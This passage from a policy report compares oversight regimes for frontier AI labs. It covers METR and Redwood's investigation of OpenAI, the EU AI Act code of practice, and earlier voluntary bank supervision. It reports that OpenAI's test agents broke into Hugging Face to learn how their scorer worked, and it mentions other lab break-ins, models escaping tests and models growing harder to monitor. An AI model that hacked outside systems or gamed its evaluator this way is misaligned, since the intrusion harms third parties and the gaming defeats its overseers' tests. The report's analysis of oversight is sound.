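OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish an outline of the scope and terms of their work. It could remove any other information that was not already public, so in principle it could have removed most of the findings, though it could not have hidden the investigation's limits.

To protect themselves, the investigators stated on the first page of the report that OpenAI had not taken out anything important without this being noted in the text. Such a statement is useful because readers can learn that something is missing without learning a secret. A safety institute could ask in its agreements for the right to make the same kind of statement.

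The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators corrected it and edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

Wijk and colleagues openly acknowledge that a company's comments carry weight because METR depends on good working relationships with developers. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators next time, and this affected their judgement during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. All supervision by consent faces this problem, but examiners seldom admit it in print.

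Even so, the investigators disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked. In July OpenAI had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored them worked. Agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Locking away the answers would therefore not have removed the agents' reason for attacking.

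The return visits are also encouraging. OpenAI could have left the investigators with 285 records and let them publish a weaker report, but it supplied more after they wrote down what they could not confirm. An auditor has similar influence over a company's directors, who would rather produce a missing document than see a qualification in the published accounts. That influence worked here with a company that seems to have wanted a credible report.

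### Congress asks for answers

Members of Congress had less success in the early weeks. On 31 July the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter raised OpenAI's apparent failure to detect and stop the agents in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). METR's agreement, made two days earlier, excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards from its scope.

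Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, went further in September by opening an investigation. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to produce documents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. He used METR and Redwood's findings about the scale of the attack, but objected that they could not query the model behind 95% of the attack activity.

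Hawley also accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving. OpenAI's own report partly supports him, because the staff on call in June knew what the agents were doing and advised against stopping. But the report also says that the leaders responsible did not understand what was happening. Outsiders would need internal messages and interviews to tell whether recklessness or poor communication was the greater fault.

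Hawley's complaint that OpenAI had redacted many important details is harder to reconcile with the investigators' statement that it had not. But the investigators meant only details that mattered to their own conclusions, and Hawley had wider questions, including some about the research model itself.

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information to assess its models' safety. He evidently thought the agencies still did not have enough, seven weeks after the disclosure and more than two years after the first agreement with the US centre. OpenAI's spokesperson referred both senators to the company's investigation and published report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

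### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. An embedded evaluator has standing access to a developer, whereas a tester usually has access to one model for one test. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

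This is the closest any frontier developer has come to offering continuing supervision. An evaluator at OpenAI in June could have heard about the message board from the team that saw it, asked about the alarm and watched the tests restart. Instead, METR and Redwood had to reconstruct events afterwards from data that OpenAI collected for them.

But an embedded evaluator would need more than access to the building. The August investigators had that, and they could not ask about safeguards or search the records themselves. An embedded evaluator would need to see incident logs as they come in, talk to staff without a manager present and choose its own questions. Otherwise a company could host an evaluator for years and have it study only the behaviour of models.

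The evaluator's tenure matters as much. An evaluator whose contract the company can end at any time always has METR's worry about future invitations. A fixed term would help, especially if the company had to explain publicly why it ended the contract early. So would a right to publish a statement that something important is missing, like the one on the first page of the August report. Neither requires a statute, and a company that really wants an independent evaluator would lose little by agreeing to both.

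An evaluator who works beside a company's staff every day may also come to share their view of what is normal. DNB's teams have outside colleagues to challenge them. A small evaluation group with evaluators at two or three companies could get some of the same benefit by rotating them, if the companies' confidentiality rules allowed it.

### The White House accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Donald Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

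On paper, the accord is more concerned with how a company is run than the US centre's agreements, which deal with models. It covers the company's internal controls and what its directors review. It also includes Meta and Nvidia, and the centre has announced no agreement with either.

If each company writes its own internal controls, however, an auditor could confirm that staff had followed them without judging whether the controls were any good. In June OpenAI's staff answered the alarm, investigated it and gave advice, which an auditor might have recorded as a procedure working normally.

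A board committee also depends on the information it receives. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company briefed it regularly afterwards. But in June the significance of the agents' behaviour had not reached the leaders in charge of responding to incidents, let alone the board. A committee would mostly learn what executives had decided to tell it unless it had its own staff or heard directly from junior employees.

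Embedded evaluators and auditors could work well together. The evaluator would find out how decisions were really made, and the auditor would check that the company had made the changes it promised. The accord would need to let the auditor see the evaluator's findings, including those the company disliked.

### Why a company might prefer a private examiner

The Hugging Face case supports the view that companies give private evaluators deeper access than they give governments. METR and Redwood read the raw reasoning of an unreleased model and questioned the people studying it, while members of Congress were writing letters. No public account describes a safety institute getting comparable access to the records of an incident.

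The case supports only a narrow conclusion, that a company in trouble may find it easier to open its records to a non-profit than to the state. Developers have also given the institutes deep access, by providing both with models without safeguards and letting the British one attack their internal monitors. OpenAI may also have shown law enforcement a great deal in private.

The reason is probably legal risk. Hugging Face had reported a crime before anyone knew who was responsible. Its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but OpenAI couldn't be sure prosecutors or other victims would agree. OpenAI's agents had also used four accounts on other online services. Anything OpenAI told a government body might reach a prosecutor, whereas METR had no power to punish it.

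That protection is weaker than it seems, because the government can also read what a private evaluator publishes. Hawley relied on METR and Redwood's report in his letter to OpenAI. If companies conclude that openness in August led to a Senate investigation in September, they may give the next investigators less access. But a secret report would not have corrected the public account of why the agents attacked, or let anyone outside OpenAI judge the work.

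The main objection to private evaluators is that a company can limit or dismiss them, and the August terms support it. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, held the data and could remove findings. As far as outsiders can tell, it used these powers fairly mildly. A company with more to hide could use the same terms to get an independent report on a harmless part of what happened. And no one can make a company invite an investigator.

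A developer can just as easily keep out a safety institute that depends on its consent. Once inside, the institute would have some advantages, because it does not need the developer's free credits and can bring in specialists from the security services. Its staff might also recognise a pattern across several companies that would each prefer to investigate alone. A sensible arrangement might have a private group investigate first and give the institute its full report, including the redacted parts. It would also need a rule on when the institute may pass those parts to prosecutors.

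### The investigation against the six questions

| Question | METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Continuity | None beyond the incident. The work took six days over three visits. The embedded evaluators promised in September would change this if they have a secure term. |
| Scope | Narrow. The investigators examined the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded safeguards, OpenAI's response and its plans for repair. |
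| Access | Deep for records of the agents' work, and included nine researchers. The investigators could not use the main model or search OpenAI's systems. |
| Change | No power to require any. OpenAI drew on the findings in its own report and decided on the remedies. |
| Refusal | No penalty. A company that refused would face suspicion, and perhaps questions from Congress. |
| Independence | Partial. The investigators took no fee and stated their limits openly, but OpenAI could redact the report and they hoped for future access. |

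The investigation did best on access, where the government agreements are weakest outside model testing. OpenAI invited the investigators on site for six days, spread over three visits, while the whole industry was watching. It was under pressure because a victim had gone public and it could no longer keep the story private. A company whose agents had misbehaved without anyone outside noticing would have had far less reason to let investigators in.

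## The EU code of practice: a voluntary text backed by law

METR and Redwood could study the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI allowed it. European officials no longer need a developer's permission. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models on the EU market to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties.

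Several developers that work with the US centre and the UK institute have also signed the EU code of practice, which sets out how to comply with the Act. Signing was voluntary, but the duties the code addresses are compulsory. The code also covers risk culture, which the published US and UK terms do not mention.

### What a signature changes

Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is only for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training uses more than a set amount of computing. The experts who led the drafting expected this chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

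Signing the code gives a company an easier way to prove that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. The Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the code, and its *General FAQ* also lists "increased trust" as a benefit. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. But according to the code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office can still act against a signatory.

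The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer that does not sign the code has the same legal duties as one that does, and must show in some other way that it meets them. A developer that left the code would be in the same position. In the United States and Britain, by contrast, a developer that leaves its agreement ends the testing.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand documents and information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct a problem, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

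A request for information under Article 91 of the Act must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. The company risks a fine if its answer is wrong, incomplete or misleading. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### Who answers for risk inside the company

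Signatories promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. The code describes one arrangement that the AI Office will presume is adequate. A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages risk. The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not run research or products. Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the system works.

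Signatories also commit to giving these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team can't test a model properly if the product teams are using all the computing power.

This structure is sensible, but a company can have a board safety committee and still miss warnings, as OpenAI did in June. The code's measure on culture is the part most relevant to that failure.

### The measure on risk culture

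Under Measure 8.3, signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". Samwald and colleagues give seven examples of what would indicate one:

- leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff
- staff can challenge decisions about risk
- people who assess risk have the incentives and independence to do so without bias
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so
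- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports
- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year
- the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risk that they reasonably believe.

The survey is close to the one DNB gives bank employees, except that the company would run it and could choose the questions. The list also only gives examples, so a signatory that ran no survey could argue that it promoted a healthy culture in other ways, and an official would find it hard to prove otherwise.

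Signatories must send the AI Office several documents without being asked. They must hand over their safety framework, unredacted, within five business days of confirming it, and the framework must say who is responsible for what. They also review the framework at least once a year and record any failure to follow it, with the reasons. They supply a risk report for each new model and generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

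The model report also includes plans for developing the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so. This gives the AI Office some information about automated research, which the voluntary agreements barely cover.

METR (2025) wrote a model framework based on the code, with separate headings for resources and risk culture. A company could write only good intentions under those headings, so an official would need to check what it does in practice. The code also obliges signatories to keep track of their "key decisions" on systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request. The table sets out some ways to use this requirement. The code does not list minutes, budgets or personnel records as evidence, but an official could reasonably ask for them.

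| Undertaking | Evidence a company might hold | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The board oversees risk | The framework and committee minutes | Follow one launch through the minutes and see whether anyone questioned it |
| A separate executive monitors risk | Job description and written advice | Find a case in which this executive objected, and see who prevailed |
| Safety staff have enough resources | Budgets and records of computing time | Compare what the safety teams requested with what they received |
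| Staff can raise concerns | Survey results and internal reports | Pick several reports and trace what happened to each |
| Nobody suffers for speaking up | Whistleblower policy and personnel records | Compare dismissals with earlier complaints and hear from former staff |

The 27 June alarm at OpenAI would be a good case for the fourth check, but OpenAI might reply that letting a test continue was routine and not a "key decision". The AI Office would also rely largely on documents. The powers described so far cover access to information and models, and none is known to let an official question junior staff in private or sit in on a board meeting, as DNB does.

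Staff can report concerns to the AI Office on their own initiative. The experts who led the drafting of the code urged the office to set up a channel for whistleblowers, and it opened one in November 2025.

### Who signed, and who did not

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The company said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions an overreach and other requirements harmful to innovation. The European Commission says xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

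Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. His second objection has some force for the culture measure. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce risk, and the code bases staff surveys and reporting channels on that general duty. DNB used the Dutch law on sound business operations in much the same way. Meta could accept every legal duty and still argue that its internal culture was its own affair.

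Bertuzzi reported that the American government had accused the Commission of forcing companies to sign. Companies did face pressure, because one that stayed out had to prove its compliance on its own and could expect more scrutiny, but Meta still stayed out. Companies signed because the law made signing useful to them, and that incentive will last longer than one that depends on good relations with a particular official or government.

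### From offers of access to formal requests

In May 2026, the Commission's powers were still three months from taking effect, and it depended on companies to offer access to their models voluntarily. OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with officials about Mythos but had not granted access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The UK institute had already tested Mythos, although it had no statutory basis. Anthropic later offered the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, Agence Europe reported.

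The AI Office used its new powers in the last week of August, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that the office had sent questions on security to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and questions on copyright to about 20 others. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. No major Chinese developer has signed the code, so the AI Office was evidently willing to question non-signatories.

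The security questions covered containment, the use of outside evaluators, and monitoring models after release. According to a legal round-up on Mondaq (2026), the AI Office reportedly also asked what companies do when a model escapes from a test. It also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that her outlet had not verified this report. If the report is right, it is the clearest example so far of what the law adds, because the British and American institutes can also call an answer inadequate but cannot make a company give a better one.

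According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic alone on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had affected Europe. It also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

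As far as is publicly known, the AI Office has not asked about risk culture, or about who can overrule a decision to continue a test or launch a model. Its question about changed practices comes closest, because a full answer from OpenAI would have to explain its new rules on who may halt a test. But a company could instead answer with a list of technical repairs. The AI Office has not published the full requests, so they may cover more than the public descriptions do.

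### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that some lawyers conclude the Act does not cover the July incidents. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

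The Commission's argument seems stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, than for the unreleased research model. Signatories promised to manage risk throughout the "entire model lifecycle", including development before launch. If a court agreed with the lawyers, the promise to manage risk before launch would be about as voluntary as the American agreements.

The dispute matters for continuing supervision because much of the risk now arises inside the companies. A regulator that could act only once a model was on sale or had escaped could not have intervened during the weeks when OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs.

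### Candour under a legal duty

Defenders of voluntary access fear that a legal duty would make companies less open, and some European evidence fits this. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said in November that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press.

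However, she also offered another explanation, that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The Anthropic case supports this, since Hardwareluxx reports that the company found its three break-ins by going back over more than 140,000 test runs. If Euronews is right, the documents that companies supplied voluntarily were already inadequate, so the formal requests can't have caused the problem.

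The companies did give the regulator some information. Euractiv refers to an earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, but no public account shows that OpenAI told either safety institute. All the companies answered the August questions, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, though nobody outside the Commission can judge how frank those answers were.

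The code is meant to make it less risky for companies to be frank. Samwald and colleagues state that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Act protects confidential information. Goodwill still matters under the law, because a company may deliver its model report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith.

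The reporting deadlines, however, give companies a reason not to search their old test runs for breaches. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's deadline was 25 July by its own account, or 21 July if Reuters' sources are right. The AI Office could demand the records that would show which date is correct. But if a company never searches its old test runs, the five-day period never begins. Signatories promise to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, and officials would have to check that they do.

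American secrecy could also limit what developers tell the AI Office. Signatories may redact a model report where national security law requires it, and the Trump administration has classified the benchmark it uses to test models' cyber capabilities. An American developer might therefore be unable to disclose how its government had rated a model.

It is too early to say whether the law has made companies more or less open. By mid-October the AI Office had found no breaches and imposed no sanctions, and no evaluation of a model under Article 92 has become public since. A dispute in which the AI Office demanded internal messages or told a company to change a profitable product would be a better test. An open letter that Uuk summarises asks the EU to use its full range of powers and warns that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. Hungary has proposed placing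 outside evaluators in the laboratories, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. This would make those declarations easier to check.

### The code and the Act against the six questions

| Question | The European arrangement up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Continuity | Good on paper, with yearly reviews and updated reports between launches. The AI Office has already returned to OpenAI and Anthropic with more questions. |
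| Scope | The widest of the AI arrangements. The code covers responsibility for risk and risk culture, but no known request has asked about culture. |
| Access | A legal right to information and models. No known right to interview staff in private or attend board meetings. |
| Change | The AI Office can require corrections. It has not publicly done so. |
| Refusal | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. Leaving the code does not end the legal duties. |
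| Independence | Good in relation to developers, whose consent the AI Office does not need. It belongs to the Commission, which faces pressure from Washington. |

Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. The experts who led the drafting had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone and pointed to the UK institute as a model for recruiting them quickly and paying them well. The existing safety staff have to read frameworks, model reports and incident reports from companies around the world. A culture team the size of DNB's, which has 13 experts, would equal about a third of the safety staff.

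## Two voluntary schemes in finance: the Bank of England before 1979 and the SEC from 2004 to 2008

Two older schemes in finance are better evidence than the EU's code of how supervision fares when firms are free to refuse, because the code has a law behind it. The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, supervised banks largely by custom until the Banking Act 1979. From 2004 to 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, supervised five investment banks that had volunteered. Each supervisor looked at whole firms and stayed in contact with them from year to year, and each scheme ended after a financial crisis.

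### Interviews in the Discount Office

George Blunden ran banking supervision at the Bank of England while it was still informal. In *The supervision of the UK banking system* (1975), he said that the role had "just evolved naturally" and that he could not point to a specific law as its basis. An Act of 1946 allowed the Bank to issue directions to banks with the Treasury's approval, but the Bank had never issued any.

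Until 1967 a senior official called the Principal of the Discount Office did the work with his deputies and about ten other staff. Each year they analysed a bank's balance sheet and usually discussed it with the bank's senior managers. They also noted the bank's reputation among other banks. Blunden considered the quality of management the most important factor in judging a bank, as DNB's supervisors would decades later. He said bankers came to the Principal's room to talk "as freely and frankly as they would in the confession box".

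According to the Bank of England's 1978 paper *Supervision of banks and other deposit-taking institutions*, its officials were closest to the discount houses and the accepting houses, two small groups of firms. Discount houses traded short-term bills and could borrow from the Bank when money was short. Accepting houses were merchant banks that guaranteed bills, which made the bills easier to sell. The big high-street banks, known as clearing banks, were in regular contact with the Bank but did not have yearly interviews about their accounts. Companies that took deposits without being recognised as banks had no formal or regular contact with the Bank.

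This approach let officials judge each bank on its own circumstances and respond to new kinds of business without waiting for a new rule. But they sent no inspectors to check the books and relied on yearly accounts. Blunden admitted that these accounts might describe the least typical day of a bank's year and often arrived so late that they were "virtually prehistoric".

### What recognition was worth

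Banks accepted supervision, in Blunden's words, "as the price of recognition". A deposit-taking company gained standing in the City of London by collecting privileges. The Bank of England decided whether to give it an account and whether to buy its bills at the best rate. Government departments controlled other privileges, such as permission to advertise for deposits without restrictions, but they consulted the Bank about who should get them.

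Goodwill and leverage are easy to confuse because the same bankers responded to both. A banker may well have been frank with the Principal because he had known him for years and trusted him. But he had first accepted the relationship because the Bank controlled things his firm needed. Companies at the bottom of the ladder had few privileges to lose, and Blunden thought they would have been "little inclined to accept close supervision" without recognition in return, however friendly the officials were.

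The Bank had most influence over a firm that was still seeking further recognitions, because it could withhold the next one until the managers dealt with a problem. Taking a recognition away from a bank already in difficulty would probably have frightened its depositors and caused the failure the Bank wanted to prevent. Neither Blunden nor the Bank's 1978 papers give an example from before the crisis of a bank that changed its conduct because the Discount Office objected. There may have been many such cases, but officials and bankers kept these conversations private.

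### The lenders outside the circle

Any British company could take deposits and lend them on. Under Section 123 of the Companies Act 1967, the Board of Trade, a government department, could certify that a company was genuinely in the banking business. These certificates, which became known as Section 123 certificates, only exempted companies from the laws on moneylenders. To get one, a company had to do the kinds of things that banks do, but nobody judged how well it did them. Some holders still claimed that the government recognised them as banks, and depositors could easily mistake this for official approval.

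In the later 1960s the authorities limited how much each recognised bank could lend. These lenders, which were outside the controls, took some of the business that the banks had to turn away and charged high rates for it. In its 1978 account of the crisis that followed, the Bank of England recalls that the larger finance houses had accepted the limits voluntarily from 1965, but that others resisted. The Bank doubted that it could or should use its 1946 powers against them, and it did not want to imply that they were proper banks.

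Recognition therefore brought benefits, but a recognised bank gave up profitable lending, and a company could grow faster by staying outside the scheme. The Bank could do little about this, because most of its influence came from privileges that these companies managed without.

In 1971 the authorities removed the limits and expected the fringe lenders to shrink, but a property boom kept them growing. They took short-term loans in the money markets and lent to property developers, whose projects took years. In November 1973 one of these lenders, London and County Securities, could not renew its deposits. It had held a Section 123 certificate for six years. It had also recruited a respected City banker to strengthen its banking business, but he had resigned within five months. Large depositors became alarmed and began to withdraw money from similar companies.

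### The lifeboat

The Bank had not been supervising most of these companies, but it feared that their collapse would bring down banks it did supervise. It set up a rescue committee with the English and Scottish clearing banks. The committee, soon nicknamed the lifeboat, first met on 28 December 1973. The bank with the closest ties to each troubled company quickly investigated it. The committee lent to companies it believed were solvent, generally at commercial rates, and the Bank of England took a tenth of the shared risk.

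By August 1974 the committee had committed almost £1,200 million, about 40% of the clearing banks' capital and reserves. The clearing banks would not commit more, so the Bank took on the additional risk alone. The lifeboat's lending peaked at £1,285 million in March 1975.

The rescue is good evidence of what informal authority can do. The clearing banks agreed to help as soon as the Bank approached them, though no law obliged them to. They had selfish reasons too, because a loss of confidence in British banking would have damaged their business abroad. But once a company was plainly insolvent, they told the Bank that they could not voluntarily put more of their shareholders' money into it.

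The committee approved support for 26 companies, eight of which later went into receivership or liquidation. According to the Bank of England, 18 of the 26 had Section 123 certificates and only five had one of the fuller recognitions. This suggests that the Bank's supervision failed mainly among companies without the fuller recognitions.

But some banks well inside the circle also got into trouble. Edward Bates joined the lifeboat in September 1974 and began a reorganisation with new shareholders in 1975. By May 1976 it was in difficulty again, and the Bank had known about its weakness for 20 months. By then the Bank was also supporting the banking arm of Slater Walker, a financial group whose investment funds held £250 million of other people's money. In both cases the Bank responded to bad news by providing support and arranging a reconstruction, because closing either bank might have alarmed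 depositors abroad.

Ministers mostly left these decisions to the Bank. An MP asked what guidance the Treasury gave on supporting the fringe lenders, and when that support would stop. Denzil Davies, a Treasury minister, replied that he should not be "drawn into questions of detail", as Hansard's *Secondary banks* records. Leaving the decisions to the Bank kept politicians out of individual rescues but made it harder for Parliament to judge how well the Bank was doing.

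### Why Parliament legislated

From the summer of 1974 the Bank asked firms for much more information. About 160 institutions, some 60 of which were not banks, sent it figures at least once a quarter on their large loans, when their debts fell due, and their dealings with companies connected to their directors. Managers then came in to discuss the figures. By 1978 the supervisory staff had grown from about 15 to about 70. The Bank wrote that companies which might have resisted "any intrusion" a year or two earlier now "positively welcomed it".

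All this was still voluntary, but the Bank's increased leverage explains it better than a sudden growth of trust. Depositors were nervous, so a company gained from having the Bank examine it regularly. The Bank was also leading the rescue that any of these companies might need. Blunden thought that with such figures the Bank could have prevented some of the trouble, "always assuming that we would have been wise enough".

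The case for a law was partly that this mood might not last. Companies had avoided the Bank when business was good, and new ones could still open without permission. The official lists of banks had also confused the public. In December 1977 a European directive settled the matter by requiring Britain to set up a formal licensing system.

The UK's *Banking Act 1979* set minimum criteria for taking deposits, allowed a recognition or licence to be withdrawn, and created a Deposit Protection Board. Nigel Lawson, a Treasury minister, told MPs that all parties had broadly supported the Act and that it would cover deposit-takers with only a few exceptions, according to Hansard's *Secondary banking safeguards*. The Bank of England intended to keep interviewing firms and dealing with each one personally. The Act's main contribution was to extend supervision to companies that did not need the Bank's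 favours.

### Five investment banks volunteer

In 2004 the SEC faced a similar gap in the law. It regulated broker-dealers, which buy and sell securities for customers and for themselves. The largest belonged to international groups, and no American agency had legal authority over some of the parent companies. In a speech published in May 2008, SEC chairman Christopher Cox said that no law required such parents to measure their capital or maintain liquidity for the group as a whole. Capital is a firm's cushion against losses, and liquidity is the cash and quickly sellable assets it uses to pay its bills.

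The SEC tried to fill the gap with the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined in 2004 and 2005. To join, a group's broker-dealer applied for an exemption from the SEC's standard capital rule, and its parent company agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group. SEC staff were supposed to inspect the firm's risk controls before the commissioners approved the exemption.

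The exemption allowed a broker-dealer to calculate its capital with mathematical models. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit that a senator had requested, firms joined the scheme for this favourable treatment and to satisfy an EU directive, which required them to show that an American regulator supervised the whole group. Without such supervision, they faced restrictions on their European operations and feared having to hold more capital or create a separate European holding company.

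The SEC therefore had leverage over the firms, some of it from European law. A similar arrangement might be possible for AI. If the EU accepted an examination by the American or British safety institute as partial proof that a developer complied with the AI Act, developers would have a reason to agree to be examined.

### What the firms reported and who checked it

Each group promised to document its risk controls and report regularly on its finances. It calculated its capital by the Basel standards, which bank supervisors from many countries had agreed on, and had to warn the SEC if its capital ratio fell below 10% or seemed likely to. It had to hold enough liquid assets to survive a year in which nobody would lend to it without collateral. It also agreed to let the SEC examine the books of the parent company and of any affiliate that lacked its own main regulator.

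The SEC had about 13 monitors, who worked in teams of three for each firm. They read the firm's filings, met regularly with its staff and wrote monthly memoranda for their superiors. A separate office of seven people carried out inspections. This was recognisably continuing supervision, though with very few people for firms of that size.

Cox later said that the SEC had no explicit legal authority to require the parent companies to report their capital, maintain liquidity or limit their leverage (how much they borrowed relative to their own capital). In July 2008 he asked Congress for these powers and for the power to restrict a weakening firm's business or make it sell parts of itself.

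After four years, people inside the SEC still disagreed about whether firms had promised to maintain the 10% ratio. The SEC Office of Inspector General treated it as a requirement, but the staff who ran the programme said that parent companies only had to report the figure, and that a fall below 10% triggered certain obligations but was not necessarily a violation.

### What staff saw at Bear Stearns

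In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that Bear Stearns was short of cash. Lenders stopped renewing even loans backed by good collateral, and by Sunday JP Morgan had agreed to buy the firm with support from the Federal Reserve. By its own figures, Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital and liquidity tests throughout. At the start of the month it had about $21 billion in liquid funds, four times the required amount.

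The Inspector General's auditors and their outside expert, a finance professor, reviewed the monitors' internal memoranda and concluded that the monitors had identified many of the right risks but had done little about them.

| What the staff knew | What they did, according to the audit |
|---|---|
| Bear Stearns' holdings of mortgage securities had grown for years and sometimes exceeded the firm's own limits. | They made no effort to limit the holdings. |
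| Its leverage was high, at about 33 to 1 before the collapse. | They did not ask it to borrow less. |
| Its risk managers were short of staff and mortgage expertise, sat beside the traders, and had not finished reviewing the firm's mortgage models. | They missed chances to press for improvements. |
| In 2006 one of its subsidiaries had problems very like those of the later mortgage crisis. | They did not press it to plan for a collapse of the mortgage market or cut its exposure. |
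| In June 2007 two hedge funds that it managed collapsed, and critics said senior managers had been absent. | They began to monitor its capital and liquidity daily, but did not review how it would communicate with lenders in a crisis. |

The audit also found that staff had never asked the board or chief executive of any of the five firms how much risk they were willing to take. The staff therefore could not tell whether Bear Stearns' directors had chosen to increase the firm's exposure to mortgages or had not noticed the increase.

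Follow-up was weak as well. The SEC approved four of the five firms before its inspectors had finished their work. The monitors had no formal system for tracking the problems they found. In 2007 Cox moved responsibility for inspections from one SEC office to another, and each office then assumed the other would deal with the old findings. Eighteen months later the new inspectors had not completed any inspections.

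The staff objected strongly that the auditors had not interviewed their senior managers, and that the expert had spent only three hours with them and treated informal notes as considered conclusions. These complaints are reasonable, and the Inspector General did not claim to have found the cause of Bear Stearns' collapse. The division in charge still agreed with 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it.

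### Too little power, or too little use of it

Cox blamed the law. When he closed the programme on 26 September 2008, he said it was now "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work", according to the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008). He argued that firms' freedom to withdraw whenever they liked had weakened the programme's authority.

The audit offers some support for this. Its expert found no sign that the SEC had even informally pressed Bear Stearns to raise more capital before March 2008. The SEC Office of Inspector General said the staff acted as though they had no mandate to do so while the firm's capital ratio stayed above 10%. Staff also said that a firm's freedom to leave the scheme created tension whenever the SEC wanted to impose tougher requirements.

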